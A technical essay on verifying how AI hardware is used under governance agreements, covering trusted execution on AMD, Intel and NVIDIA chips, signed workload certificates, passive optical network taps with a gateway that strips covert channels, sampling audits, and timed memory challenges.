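A network card can record every byte that a server sends, but not which model produced it. A verifier with only a traffic log has to repeat part of the computation to identify the model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is inside the chip that does the computing, so a program running there can hash the model as it loads and sign a statement that connects the model to its output. The verifier does not have to rerun the model, so small differences between runs do not matter.

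A TEE also shuts out the operator's software, so a verifier has to trust only the chip, its firmware and the program inside the TEE. Baker and colleagues compare six ways to verify AI agreements and conclude that features built into AI chips could eventually leave the smallest margins of error. They also warn of unsolved technical problems and of suppliers that a rival state may not trust.

### How a processor isolates a virtual machine

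Cloud servers usually run virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor creates them and divides the hardware among them, and it can normally read all their memory. AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) and Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) block the hypervisor's access to a protected machine's data while still letting it create machines and allocate hardware.

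*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version. A small separate processor on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, generates a random VM Encryption Key (VEK) for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, where the hypervisor cannot read it. Data stays unencrypted inside the chip, and the controller encrypts it on the way out to the memory modules. When the virtual machine pauses, the hardware also encrypts its register contents.

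Encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from moving encrypted pages or restoring old copies of them. Suppose a program numbers the statements it signs and has reached 5,000. If the hypervisor saved the right page of memory at number 4,000, it could restore that page, and the program would issue the same thousand numbers again. SEV-SNP prevents this with a Reverse Map Table, which lists the owner of each page of physical memory and the address the owner uses for it. The processor checks the table when a virtual machine uses its private memory and when the hypervisor tries to write there. If the hypervisor substitutes another page, the virtual machine gets an error instead of old data, and it should then shut down.

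TDX gives similar protection in a different way. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains that each protected machine has its own memory key, accessible only to the processor. The TDX Module, software signed by Intel, handles the sensitive parts of managing these machines. Its source code is public, but customers have to trust that Intel built the signed version from that code.

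### What the processor signs

While AMD's Secure Processor builds a virtual machine, it computes a running hash over every page it loads:

Dₙ = SHA-384(Dₙ₋₁, SHA-384(pageₙ), addressₙ, typeₙ, permissionsₙ)

Each hash value depends on the one before, so changing a byte, moving a page or loading two pages in a different order changes the final hash. In a typical launch, the hash covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel, the first small file system, the kernel's settings and the initial state of the processor. It does not cover anything the machine loads after start-up.

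The virtual machine can then request an attestation report of about one kilobyte. These are the fields that matter most for verification:

| Field | Content | What a verifier does with it |
|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT | The final launch hash | Compares it with the hash of approved software |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes chosen by the virtual machine | Looks for its own nonce, or for the hash of a key or document |
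| POLICY | Launch rules, including whether debugging is allowed | Rejects the report if debugging is on |
| REPORTED_TCB | Firmware versions behind the signing key | Rejects versions with known flaws |
| PLATFORM_INFO | State of the machine's security features | Confirms that the required protections are active |
| CHIP_ID | A number unique to the processor | Tells one machine from another |

The Secure Processor signs the report with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from secrets fused into the chip and from the firmware versions. AMD's signing key for that processor family (the ASK) certifies the VCEK, and AMD's root key (the ARK) certifies the ASK. A careful verifier keeps its own copy of the ARK, because an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a false one.

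Cloud companies that do not want to reveal which chip they are using can instead sign with a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), whose certificate leaves out the chip's number. That makes sense for ordinary customers, but a regulator that has to account for every machine should require the VCEK.

In TDX, the signed report is called a quote and also covers a measurement of the virtual machine. Intel's Provisioning Certification Service supplies the certificates for checking the quote. Cheng and colleagues point out that TDX attestation relies on an older Intel technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), so SGX also has to be secure.

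### Bringing the accelerator inside

Trusted execution for AI has to cover accelerators as well as the processor, because accelerators do most of the computation. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues still described accelerators as outside TDX's protection. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for its graphics processors (GPUs) with the Hopper generation, whose best-known chip is the H100.

NVIDIA has published little about the internal design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100. A protected session starts roughly like this:

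1. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware as each component starts.
2. NVIDIA's driver, inside the protected virtual machine, opens a session with the GPU using SPDM, the same protocol that BlueField cards use for attestation. The two sides agree on a master secret without sending it over the connection.
3. Both sides derive session keys from the secret. On an H100 there are 44, with separate keys for different engines and directions of travel.
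4. Software in the virtual machine fetches the GPU's certificates. The chain runs from an Attestation Key, through the chip's fused Device Identity Key, up to NVIDIA's root.
5. The GPU signs a report with 64 measurement records. The software compares them with NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware.
6. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to accept work.

The virtual machine verifies the GPU, but not vice versa. A remote party has to verify the virtual machine through the processor's own report.

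On Hopper, the processor and the GPU exchange data through bounce buffers, areas of ordinary memory that both can access. The virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in the buffer. The GPU copies it into protected memory, decrypts it and checks an authentication tag. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in the NVIDIA paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that each side keeps its own message counter and uses it in decryption. If the operator records a message and sends it again, the counters no longer match and decryption fails.

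The GPU also closes its usual management routes. Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million register locations from the host. With protection off, 7.94% returned a nonzero value. With protection on, only 1,042 locations (0.02%) did, and no public document explains what those locations do.

Gu and colleagues found a weakness in the channel that carries management commands to the GPU. The channel encrypts the contents of the commands but leaves most of the accompanying information readable and open to change. A hostile host could therefore follow the commands and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. This is a modest leak for a customer worried about privacy, but a verifier should take the weakness more seriously, because a certificate is only useful if the GPU did what the approved program told it to do. The researchers reported the weakness to NVIDIA and did not show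 that it could alter a model's output.

The planned replacement for bounce buffers is inline encryption, in which the hardware at each end of the link encrypts everything that crosses it. The IDE standard specifies this encryption, and the TDISP standard lets the virtual machine accept the GPU as part of its protected area. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support the scheme. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has the necessary hardware, but Nertney and Mandakolathur described inline encryption as a future option in August 2025. Tests published in June 2026 still used bounce buffers.

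### From one GPU to a rack

A large model needs many GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections. NVIDIA has extended protection to these connections in stages.

| Generation | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Eight GPUs in one virtual machine | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Eight GPUs in one virtual machine | Encrypted |
| Rubin (NVL72) | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Encrypted |

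For the eight-GPU Hopper mode, NVIDIA extended attestation to the switches that connect the GPUs. Software support has sometimes come months after the hardware. NVIDIA's (2025) August release notes listed the B200 only in single-GPU mode, although the company's white paper from the same month described the eight-GPU mode. VentureBeat called the Rubin rack, announced in January 2026, the first platform to protect processors, GPUs and NVLink together at rack scale.

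A training cluster is much larger than a single rack. The company with ten thousand accelerators would need about 140 Rubin racks, and its training data would still have to cross an ordinary network between them. The virtual machines at each end can encrypt that traffic, but somebody has to write and approve the encryption software.

### What protection costs

Developers will resist a verification method that wastes much of their hardware's performance. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured this loss by running the same work with and without protection on a server with eight B200s. They did not test security. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company.

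| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Serving a model on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Serving a model on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Serving a large model on four GPUs, adapted software | About 1.5% |
| Serving a large model on eight GPUs, adapted software | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Most of the avoidable loss comes from how software sends work to the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on, because it crosses an encrypted channel. In one test, the serving software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which accounts for nearly all of the 2.28 milliseconds that protection added to the step. Software can avoid this by recording a whole step in advance and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test, that reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Protection also slowed the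 standard software by forcing it to wait for each new piece of text to come back from the GPU before continuing.

The performance loss in training is harder to avoid because it comes from encrypting the data that GPUs exchange. A loss of 10–13% would equal the computing power of 1,000 to 1,300 of the company's accelerators. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, so the loss in a real training cluster could be higher.

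NVIDIA's own results for the newer B300 are similar. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, but its table shows losses of 1.0% to 7.5% in the amount of text produced. Speed therefore no longer looks like a strong objection to using trusted execution for serving models.

Protection has another drawback specific to governance. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU switches off its performance counters in the fully protected mode because they could reveal what a program is doing. Ansari discusses proposals to adapt the same counters to measure how much computation a chip has performed. A verifier that wanted both full protection and this measurement would need NVIDIA to redesign how the counters work.

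### Combining evidence from two chipmakers

A protected AI server produces evidence from at least two manufacturers. Someone has to check the processor's report against Intel's or AMD's certificates and each GPU's report against NVIDIA's. Intel (2026) offers an appraisal service, Intel Trust Authority, that combines the results for TDX servers:

1. Software in the virtual machine collects a TDX quote and a report from each GPU, up to eight in one request.
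2. Intel's service checks the quote and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
3. NVIDIA's service checks the signatures, certificates and nonces, and compares the measurements with its reference values. It returns a signed result.
4. Intel's service checks NVIDIA's signature and places the result inside its own signed token, next to the findings about the processor.

The token gives an overall pass or fail for the GPUs, followed by details for each one, including the firmware and driver versions, whether debugging is disabled and whether secure boot is on. The company with ten thousand accelerators, at eight per server, would need 1,250 tokens to cover its cluster once.

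Intel recommends the combined check because it does not consider a GPU a complete TEE on its own. The virtual machine controls what the GPU receives and holds the session keys. If the operator controls the virtual machine, a genuine GPU will run whatever the operator wants. The verifier must also confirm that both sets of evidence come from the same server, since a prover could submit a report from another machine.

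The combined check is convenient, but a regulator that accepts its token relies on the keys, reference values and online services of both Intel and NVIDIA. Intel also offers a local program that checks the GPU reports without sending them to NVIDIA, but it still downloads reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable during an ordinary combined check, Intel issues no token, so a verifier should not treat every missing token as a sign of cheating.

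### A certificate for one answer

Suppose the company's model has passed a safety test. A regulator later receives a worrying answer from the company's service and asks whether the tested model produced it. The company wants to prove that the tested model did, but without handing over the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model.

A workload certificate could settle the matter. The design below uses a method that Asad and colleagues describe, in which a virtual machine writes a list of claims and puts the list's hash in REPORT_DATA.

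1. The company and the regulator agree on the source code of a virtual machine that contains a serving program and has no remote login. Each builds it and computes the launch hash, M.
2. The laboratory that ran the safety test gives the regulator W, the SHA-384 hash of the weights it tested. W is only 48 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the weights.
3. The company starts the virtual machine, and the processor measures it. The serving program checks the GPUs and stops if any of them fails.
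4. The program loads the weights and hashes them. It also generates a signing key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
5. The program writes a list containing the hash of the weights, its public key, a hash of the GPU evidence and the regulator's nonce. It puts the hash of this list in REPORT_DATA, and the processor signs the report.
6. For every answer, the program signs a short record. The record contains the hash of the weights, a serial number, a hash of the prompt and a hash of the answer.

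The program has to hash the weights itself because they load after start-up, when the processor has finished measuring. A model with 229 billion parameters stored at four bits each has about 115 gigabytes of weights. Hashing them at one gigabyte a second takes about two minutes at each start-up.

When the regulator asks about the answer, the company supplies the record, the list and the processor's report. The regulator follows the certificates up to AMD's root key and checks that MEASUREMENT equals M. It hashes the list and compares the result with REPORT_DATA. It then uses the program's public key, which is in the list, to check the signature on the record. Finally, it confirms that the hash of the weights equals W and that the hash of the answer matches the text it received.

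Here is how three attempts to cheat would fail:

- The company serves a cheaper model. The program hashes the cheaper weights, and the result differs from W.
- The company changes the program so that it always reports W. The virtual machine then has a different launch hash, which does not match M.
- The company writes a false record on an ordinary computer. It does not have the private key that matches the public key in the list, so the signature fails. (This assumes that the company has not extracted the processor's own signing key, which would let it forge the whole report.)

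Many prompts are short, so anyone with the record could guess them by hashing likely prompts until one matched. The program should therefore add a long random number to each prompt and answer before hashing them, and give the numbers only to people entitled to check the record.

The same method can cover the safety test, and so give evidence of compliance as well as accuracy. A program in a TEE could load the weights, run an agreed set of questions and sign the score together with W. The regulator would then know that the model that received this score also produced the answer, without having seen the model.

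The first step may be the hardest in practice. Serving software changes often, and a company may consider its code almost as valuable as its weights. If the regulator cannot read the program, M identifies the program but gives no reason to believe the records that the program signs. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of how trusted system software could establish which code, model and data a workload uses when the prover may be trying to disguise them. Certificates for training are further off. Ansari places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 governance mechanisms he reviewed.

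Certificates also cannot establish completeness, because the company could run something else on the next rack.

### Services already on sale

Ordinary cloud companies offer the hardware for such certificates. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two language models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on a rented cloud machine with one protected H100. Google Cloud, among others, offers this combination of chips. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud.

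A customer who rents such a machine can confirm, without trusting the cloud company's software, that the processor and GPU are genuine, that their firmware is current, that debugging is off and that the virtual machine started with the customer's own software. NVIDIA recommends making this check a condition of access, so that the owner of a model releases the decryption key for the weights only after the machine passes. If it fails, the weights stay encrypted and the cloud company cannot use them.

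In October 2026 NVIDIA extended this arrangement to developers of frontier models. Its Confidential Bare Metal option is meant to protect their models and data when they run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by someone else, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

In these services, the party inside the TEE checks the evidence. AI governance differs because the regulator distrusts the developer, who wrote the software inside the TEE. A chatbot user is in a similar position and, to check anything, would need the attestation report, a published copy of the software and a connection that provably ends inside the TEE. The user learns very little from knowing that a service runs in confidential mode, since that mode would protect a dishonest program just as well.

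### What the guarantee leaves out

NVIDIA's white paper states which attacks its protection is meant to stop. Asad et al. and Cheng et al. describe the equivalent limits for the processors.

| Threat | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile hypervisor or host operating system | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Devices that read or alter traffic outside the chip | Not covered when they tap the memory bus | Covered in part; no defence against physically restoring old memory | Covered for the link to the processor |
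| Opening the chip or disturbing its power | Not covered | Disturbing the power is not covered | Not covered |
| Refusing to run the work, or cutting the power | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Flaws in the software inside the TEE | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The limitation in the last row applies to every use of attestation. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior." The processor will report the correct hash even if the approved software has a back door or an attacker breaks in an hour after start-up.

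The physical limits matter more for verification, where the operator is the potential adversary. Asad and colleagues observe that SEV-SNP's design assumes the cloud company may attack through the hypervisor it operates but will not attack the chip physically. A regulator cannot make the second assumption about a prover that may be hiding a forbidden training run.

The GPU has the same problem, because its protection depends on the processor's. NVIDIA aims to stop simple devices from reading the link between the two chips, but the virtual machine that holds the session keys is in the processor's memory. Battering RAM and TEE.Fail demonstrated attacks on current processors using devices on the memory bus. In the certificate example, an operator who could restore old memory in this way might make the serving program reuse its serial numbers, and one who could read the memory might take the program's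 signing key.

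## The case for physical observation of the wires

Attested network cards and trusted execution both depend on a secret key inside a chip that the prover owns and a vendor made. Researchers who favour physical observation doubt that rival states will agree on such a chip, so they look for evidence that does not need one. Each side would install its own devices, built from chips it trusts, and watch everything the other side's devices send and receive. The only parts both sides would have to trust are a few simple optical ones, which they could inspect together.

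Cankaya states this view most fully in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation. Cankaya advises the field to put much less effort into processors that two rival states could both trust, and calls for equipment that fits existing data centres and uses parts already on sale, so that states could deploy it in weeks or months.

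The approach is meant to withstand a dishonest vendor. No accelerator signs anything, so the vendor can't use its certificates to forge evidence. A state that corrupts a chip supply chain would have to reach the chips that its rival made or chose for itself. An operator with physical possession of the hardware is harder to defend against, because it could run a cable around the recording device. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the people who enter and the cables that carry the evidence. The verifier needs considerable say over custody, although it no longer has to trust the prover's chips.

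### How a splitter copies light

An optical fibre carries data as rapid changes in laser light. The simplest passive splitter is two glass fibres fused side by side, so some light crosses from one into the other. Both outputs carry the same pattern, but dimmer. The splitter has no power supply, processor or memory, so an attacker has no software to change. Cankaya describes it as "glass touching glass" and suggests making splitters easy to remove, so that inspectors could pick one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

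Copying uses up light, and fast links have little to spare. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB). A loss of 3 dB is about half the light, and 10 dB is nine-tenths of it. According to FOA's *Testing Fiber Optic Couplers, Splitters Or Other Passive Devices*, the loss to each output of an even two-way split is ideally 3 dB and typically 4 dB.

Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, therefore proposes uneven splits. If a share s of the light stays on the working link, the link loses −10 log₁₀(s) dB:

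- A 90/10 split costs the working link 0.46 dB, and the observer's copy is 10 dB weaker than the original.
- A 95/5 split costs the working link 0.22 dB, and the copy is 13 dB weaker.

Joints and imperfections add up to 0.3 dB of loss. At current 400-gigabit speeds, a good receiver reading the 10% copy might have 2.7 dB to spare or fall 0.3 dB short, depending on the strength of the laser. The next generation of links will probably need amplifiers. Even a loss of 0.5 dB would noticeably increase failures across a large data centre, because some links are already close to their limit.

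### Traffic at the boundary and traffic inside

Network engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world "north-south". It includes prompts, answers, file downloads and administrators' commands. Traffic between machines inside the data centre is "east-west", and includes storage traffic and the exchanges between accelerators on the back-end network.

Cankaya recommends starting at the cluster's boundary. A prover has to send instructions in and get results out, so in theory a perfect record of the traffic there would make every other tap unnecessary. The boundary also has fewer cables and much less traffic. A tap there can briefly delay each message to clean it, whereas the same delay inside the cluster would slow down accelerators that are waiting for one another.

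Inside the data centre, taps on the storage network could show which models the servers load, which training data they read and when they save their progress. Taps between accelerators could capture a computation's intermediate results, which are detailed enough to practically identify it. But the links between one unit of 256 GPUs and other units can carry a combined total of about 205 terabits a second, and nobody could afford to store all that traffic.

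The verifier would instead put a splitter on each of these links and use an optical switch to send one fibre at a time, chosen at random, to a recorder. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would still mean handling about 20 gigabits a second. The prover would not know which link the recorder was connected to, so any transfer might be recorded. This does not work for the copper links inside a rack, because electrical signals cannot be split passively.

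The boundary can enclose less than a whole building. Cankaya and colleagues build on the "digital perimeters" proposed by Harack and colleagues, in which devices commit to the traffic of a defined cluster. For serving models, the perimeter could enclose a few hundred accelerators. A large training run would need either a perimeter around all its machines or taps on the links between them.

### The Secure Gateway Device

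A sender can hide information in the way it sends a message, so recording the text of every message at the boundary would not be enough. Networks carry data in small units called packets, and each packet has a header with addresses and technical numbers, some of which the sender can choose freely. For example, a client can signal one bit by choosing whether to open a connection from port 5000 or port 5001. At 1,000 connections a second, this is about 10 megabytes a day. A server opening its own connections typically has 28,232 ports to choose from, so it can signal nearly 15 bits with each connection.

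Cankaya and colleagues' Secure Gateway Device removes these choices and then hashes what remains. It sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts internet traffic, so it usually handles readable data. An outgoing packet passes through it as follows.

1. A component called the active warden replaces the header fields that the sender could choose. It sets unused padding to zero and fills fields that must be unpredictable with random numbers.
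2. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries much less information.
3. A hash processor computes one hash over the contents of a group of packets. The headers are left out of the hash, so the prover does not have to store them.
4. The packets continue to the customer, and the hash leaves on a separate fibre for the verifier.

The two sides generate the random numbers together with a coin-flip protocol, because a side that chose them alone could hide a message in them. The numbers do not follow a fixed rule because outsiders who could predict certain fields could hijack connections. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it before either reveals its own. The devices then combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If the prover picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101.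 Neither side can steer the result, because each must commit before it sees the other's number. The devices prepare long lists of these numbers in advance so that packets do not have to wait, and use them in strict order so that both sides know which number should come next.

The hash processor belongs to the verifier, yet it reads the prover's confidential traffic. The prover accepts this because the processor can send data out only over the fibre that carries the hashes, and a second splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover has the original data, so it can recompute each hash and confirm that the processor sent nothing else.

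A dishonest hash processor could still send correct hashes and hide a message in their timing or in small changes to the light. To prevent this, the hashes first pass through one of the prover's devices, which converts the light into an electrical signal and sends out new light on its own schedule. That device could alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the device's output to the verifier's processor for comparison.

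| Device | Whose it is | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Random-number generators | One from each side | Each commits before seeing the other's number |
| Active warden | Either side's | Both watch its output and know which random numbers it should use |
| Hash processor | Verifier's | The prover recomputes every hash from its own data |
| Re-timer for the hashes | Prover's | The verifier compares the hashes before and after |

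The prover may also worry that the gateway will edit its traffic. To check for this, the prover can put splitters on both sides of the gateway and compare the messages going in with those coming out.

As with workload certificates, a verifier can guess short texts from their hashes. If every hash covered a single token, a word fragment produced by a language model, the verifier would need to try only about 200,000 possibilities. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. If about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a text, as they assume, the chip could work out passages of up to about six tokens. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing a hundred packets together, either of which would prevent this.

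All these checks between the two sides are necessary because the scheme depends on the taps. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya describes the taps as a critical point of failure for both parties.

### From a commitment to a challenge

Suppose the company with ten thousand accelerators has installed these gateways. Two customers receive answers of 120 and 70 tokens, at one token per packet, and the gateway hashes packets in groups of 150.

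1. The first hash, h₁, covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The remaining 40 tokens go into the next hash, h₂.
2. Both sides store h₁ and note when it arrived. The gateway does not attach a time of its own, because the last digits could carry a hidden message.
3. The company keeps the prompts and the answers. It also writes a manifest, a list of what each hash covers, and records the settings needed to repeat the computation.
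4. Weeks later the verifier picks h₁ at random and sends it to an audit facility over a link that carries data in only one direction.
5. The company supplies the text behind h₁, the two prompts, the manifest entries and the settings.
6. Computers in the facility hash the text and compare the result with h₁. They then run the declared model on the prompts and check that it produces the same answers.
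7. Other software checks whether the work broke any rules, for example by using a model that had not passed its safety test.
8. The computers compare their conclusions. If they agree, a short result goes to both sides.

Cankaya proposes at least three separate sets of computers for the facility, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would all sit in an isolated room on the prover's site, so confidential data would never leave. The facility might need only three racks, which makes strict guarding practical. The guarding would also be essential, because the verifier's computers would handle the prover's model weights.

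Perhaps none of the three parties can build a fast AI accelerator that it trusts. Each could instead use a small trusted computer to control an ordinary accelerator. The small computer sends the accelerator the prompt and the model, but not the answer that the company claims, and compares the accelerator's output with that answer itself. A corrupted accelerator then cannot simply copy the claimed answer.

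If the company cannot produce text that matches h₁, it has failed the challenge. A replay that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because it could mean a false declaration or a technical fault, and exact replay is difficult. If the three sets of computers disagree, nothing leaves the room and the two sides investigate. They need to agree in advance how many such faults they will tolerate, because a dishonest device could leak one bit with each fault it caused.

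The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so later checks could still catch a violation that a company hides from this year's. This looks like an advantage over a certificate that a chip issues once, although the advantage lasts only as long as the prover has to keep the data.

Nuclear arms control has also used machines that process secret data and reveal only a conclusion. CIVET, one of the systems Cankaya cites, analysed radiation from a warhead on simple, inspectable hardware and showed inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

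Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the audit room. They prove cryptographically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing its private inputs. With zkLLM, one A100 GPU took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,200 proofs would take one GPU about 30 days, or 30 GPUs one day. The method does not yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI accelerators, and larger models would take longer.

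### How much data, and how many checks

Traffic at the boundary is surprisingly light. Cankaya starts from a unit of 32 servers with 256 GPUs and uses speeds that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published for its own service. Such a unit produces about 385,000 tokens a second. Services often send each token in a separate message with a good deal of formatting around it, so Cankaya allows 250 bytes per token:

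385,000 × 250 bytes = 96 megabytes a second, or about 0.77 gigabits a second.

An ordinary 10-gigabit network card could handle that. The company's ten thousand accelerators would make up about 39 such units, which together would send out roughly 30 gigabits a second. The company would have to store about 10 petabytes a month, far less than if every server's card ran at full speed. The estimate covers only text sent to customers, and nobody has published what else crosses the boundary of a large AI data centre.

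Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,260 petabytes of storage a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which is under 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate is deliberately high, because the prover could compress the data and leave out formatting that it can reconstruct.

The verifier would check only a small sample of these records. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k checks catch at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula used in the discussion of covert adversaries. When 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance. Other sample sizes give the following chances.

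| Random checks | Chance of catching 1% false records | Chance of catching 0.1% false records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Over 99.9% |

If a fraction p of the records is false, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/p checks. In the company's cluster, 0.1% of the records corresponds to the normal output of ten accelerators. Baker and colleagues worry about violations involving thousands of chips, so a few thousand checks should be enough to find false records on that scale. The formula assumes that the cheating leaves false records, but a hidden computation with a very small output might leave few or none.

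With 150 tokens behind each hash, 3,200 checks cover 480,000 tokens, which the company's cluster produces in about 0.03 seconds. The audit facility must also process the prompt and the earlier part of an answer before it can reproduce the rest, but the audit would still need only a tiny fraction of the cluster's computing power.

### What the taps would cost

Nobody has built this system, so all the available costs are estimates. Those of Cankaya cover materials and leave out guards, enclosures and inspections.

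| Part of the network | What the taps would record | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary with the outside world | Hashes of all traffic | About 0.01% or less |
| Storage network | Hashes of all traffic | 0.3–0.5%, or 0.6–0.75% by a second estimate |
| Optical links between accelerators | Random samples | 0.2–1.5%, depending on the level |
| Copper links inside a rack | Samples, with the manufacturer's help | No estimate |

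The boundary figure leaves a wide margin for error. For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya multiplied the expected traffic by 100 and still found that about 150 FPGAs and 300 transceivers (modules that convert between light and electrical signals) would be enough. They would cost $885,000, while Colossus 1, a data centre of that size belonging to the AI company xAI, cost about $9.3 billion.

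The two estimates for storage come from different parts of the same analysis. The components it lists cost $35,000 to $60,000 for a 256-GPU unit worth about $12 million, which fits the lower range. A unit without suitable optical links would also need about $40,000 of new transceivers, bringing the total close to the higher range.

Breakdowns could cost the prover more than the equipment does. All of a unit's outside traffic passes through the gateway, so a failed gateway cuts the unit off from its customers. At $2 per million tokens, a unit that produces 385,000 tokens a second earns about $66,000 a day, so the operator would probably insist on a spare gateway.

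A shortage of optical switches could also delay a worldwide system. The sampling design uses one switch for every 256 GPUs. By 2027 the world may have computing power equal to 100 million H100s, which would need about 390,000 switches. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023 and, according to one forecast, will make just over 50,000 in 2029. Cankaya therefore expects a gradual rollout that starts at the boundary, then moves to storage, and finally to the links between accelerators.

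### Stock exchanges already do something similar

Financial regulators require exchanges and trading firms to keep accurate, time-stamped records, partly because some traders try to hide what they do. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices from the network company Arista to copy, time-stamp and record its traffic. Comparable equipment can capture traffic at up to 400 gigabits a second.

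Many of these devices use FPGAs, which can process traffic without running any software, leaving a remote intruder much less to attack. FPGAs also seem fast enough to hash the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate from published designs that twelve hashing circuits could process about 410 gigabits a second and take up 13% of an FPGA that costs around $4,000. A dedicated tap might therefore keep up with the traffic more easily than the general-purpose processor cores of a DPU.

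Other parts of the gateway also have precedents. Researchers at Rice University built NetWarden, an active warden that runs on a programmable network switch. The German company Infodas sells an FPGA network card for classified networks. A secure facility configures the FPGA after manufacture, so an attacker in the chip factory would not know which circuit it would contain.

These examples show that the components work at high speed, but each system has to satisfy only its owner. The exchange chose its own recording devices and can trust them. An AI verifier and prover would have to rely on the same installation while each suspected the other of tampering with it, and none of the commercial systems has had to meet that condition.

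### Timed memory challenges

Taps record data as it crosses the wires. A verifier could also test what a machine holds in memory by sending it a query and timing the response. Cankaya treats this test as an optional second source of evidence.

Suppose the company says that a server has a particular model loaded. The verifier's probe requests the data at an unpredictable position in the model. If the model is in the server's main memory, reading the data takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds. If the server has to fetch the data from another server, even a very fast network adds one or two microseconds. Timing on a well-tuned connection varies by tens to a few hundred nanoseconds, so the delay should stand out.

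The same method can show that a machine has no room for anything else. The verifier sends enough random numbers to fill the entire memory and then asks for some of them back. The server cannot compress random numbers, so it can return them all only if it has overwritten everything it held before. *Memory Wipes*, by Amodo, a hardware engineering company that develops verification equipment, calls this a proof of secure erasure.

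The sampling formula applies here too. If a server with 1,000 gigabytes of memory secretly keeps a 100-gigabyte model, it has room for only 90% of the random numbers. Thirty random questions would have about a 96% chance of exposing it, provided it cannot fetch the missing numbers from elsewhere in time. After a successful wipe, the company would have to reload any hidden model over links that may be tapped.

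A wipe interrupts normal work. Cankaya estimates that filling the fast memory of a unit of several hundred accelerators would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives would take hours. The method also needs a probe close to the memory, because delays in a larger network would hide the timing difference. When the working paper appeared, Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a probe on the network could distinguish one server's memory from another's.

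### What had been built by 2026

In mid-2026, the complete gateway was still a design. Cankaya and colleagues had simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly a twentieth of what one 256-GPU unit would need. Nobody had yet built an active warden directly into an FPGA's circuits, the form Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require. *Fides*, an open-source project, implements a traffic-hashing tap, but only in software and on artificial data.

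Amodo had made the most progress with physical equipment. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* measured how fast ordinary processors and DPUs can hash network traffic. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after 28 July 2026, said the company was building a pilot that combined network taps with repeated computation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs, but reported no results from the pilot.

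Amodo had also built a prototype that uses DPUs to limit how fast groups of accelerators can communicate. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments with AI accelerators in which such limits distinguished training from serving. Limiting communication is simpler than tapping it and could prevent some kinds of training, but it would not record what the accelerators did.

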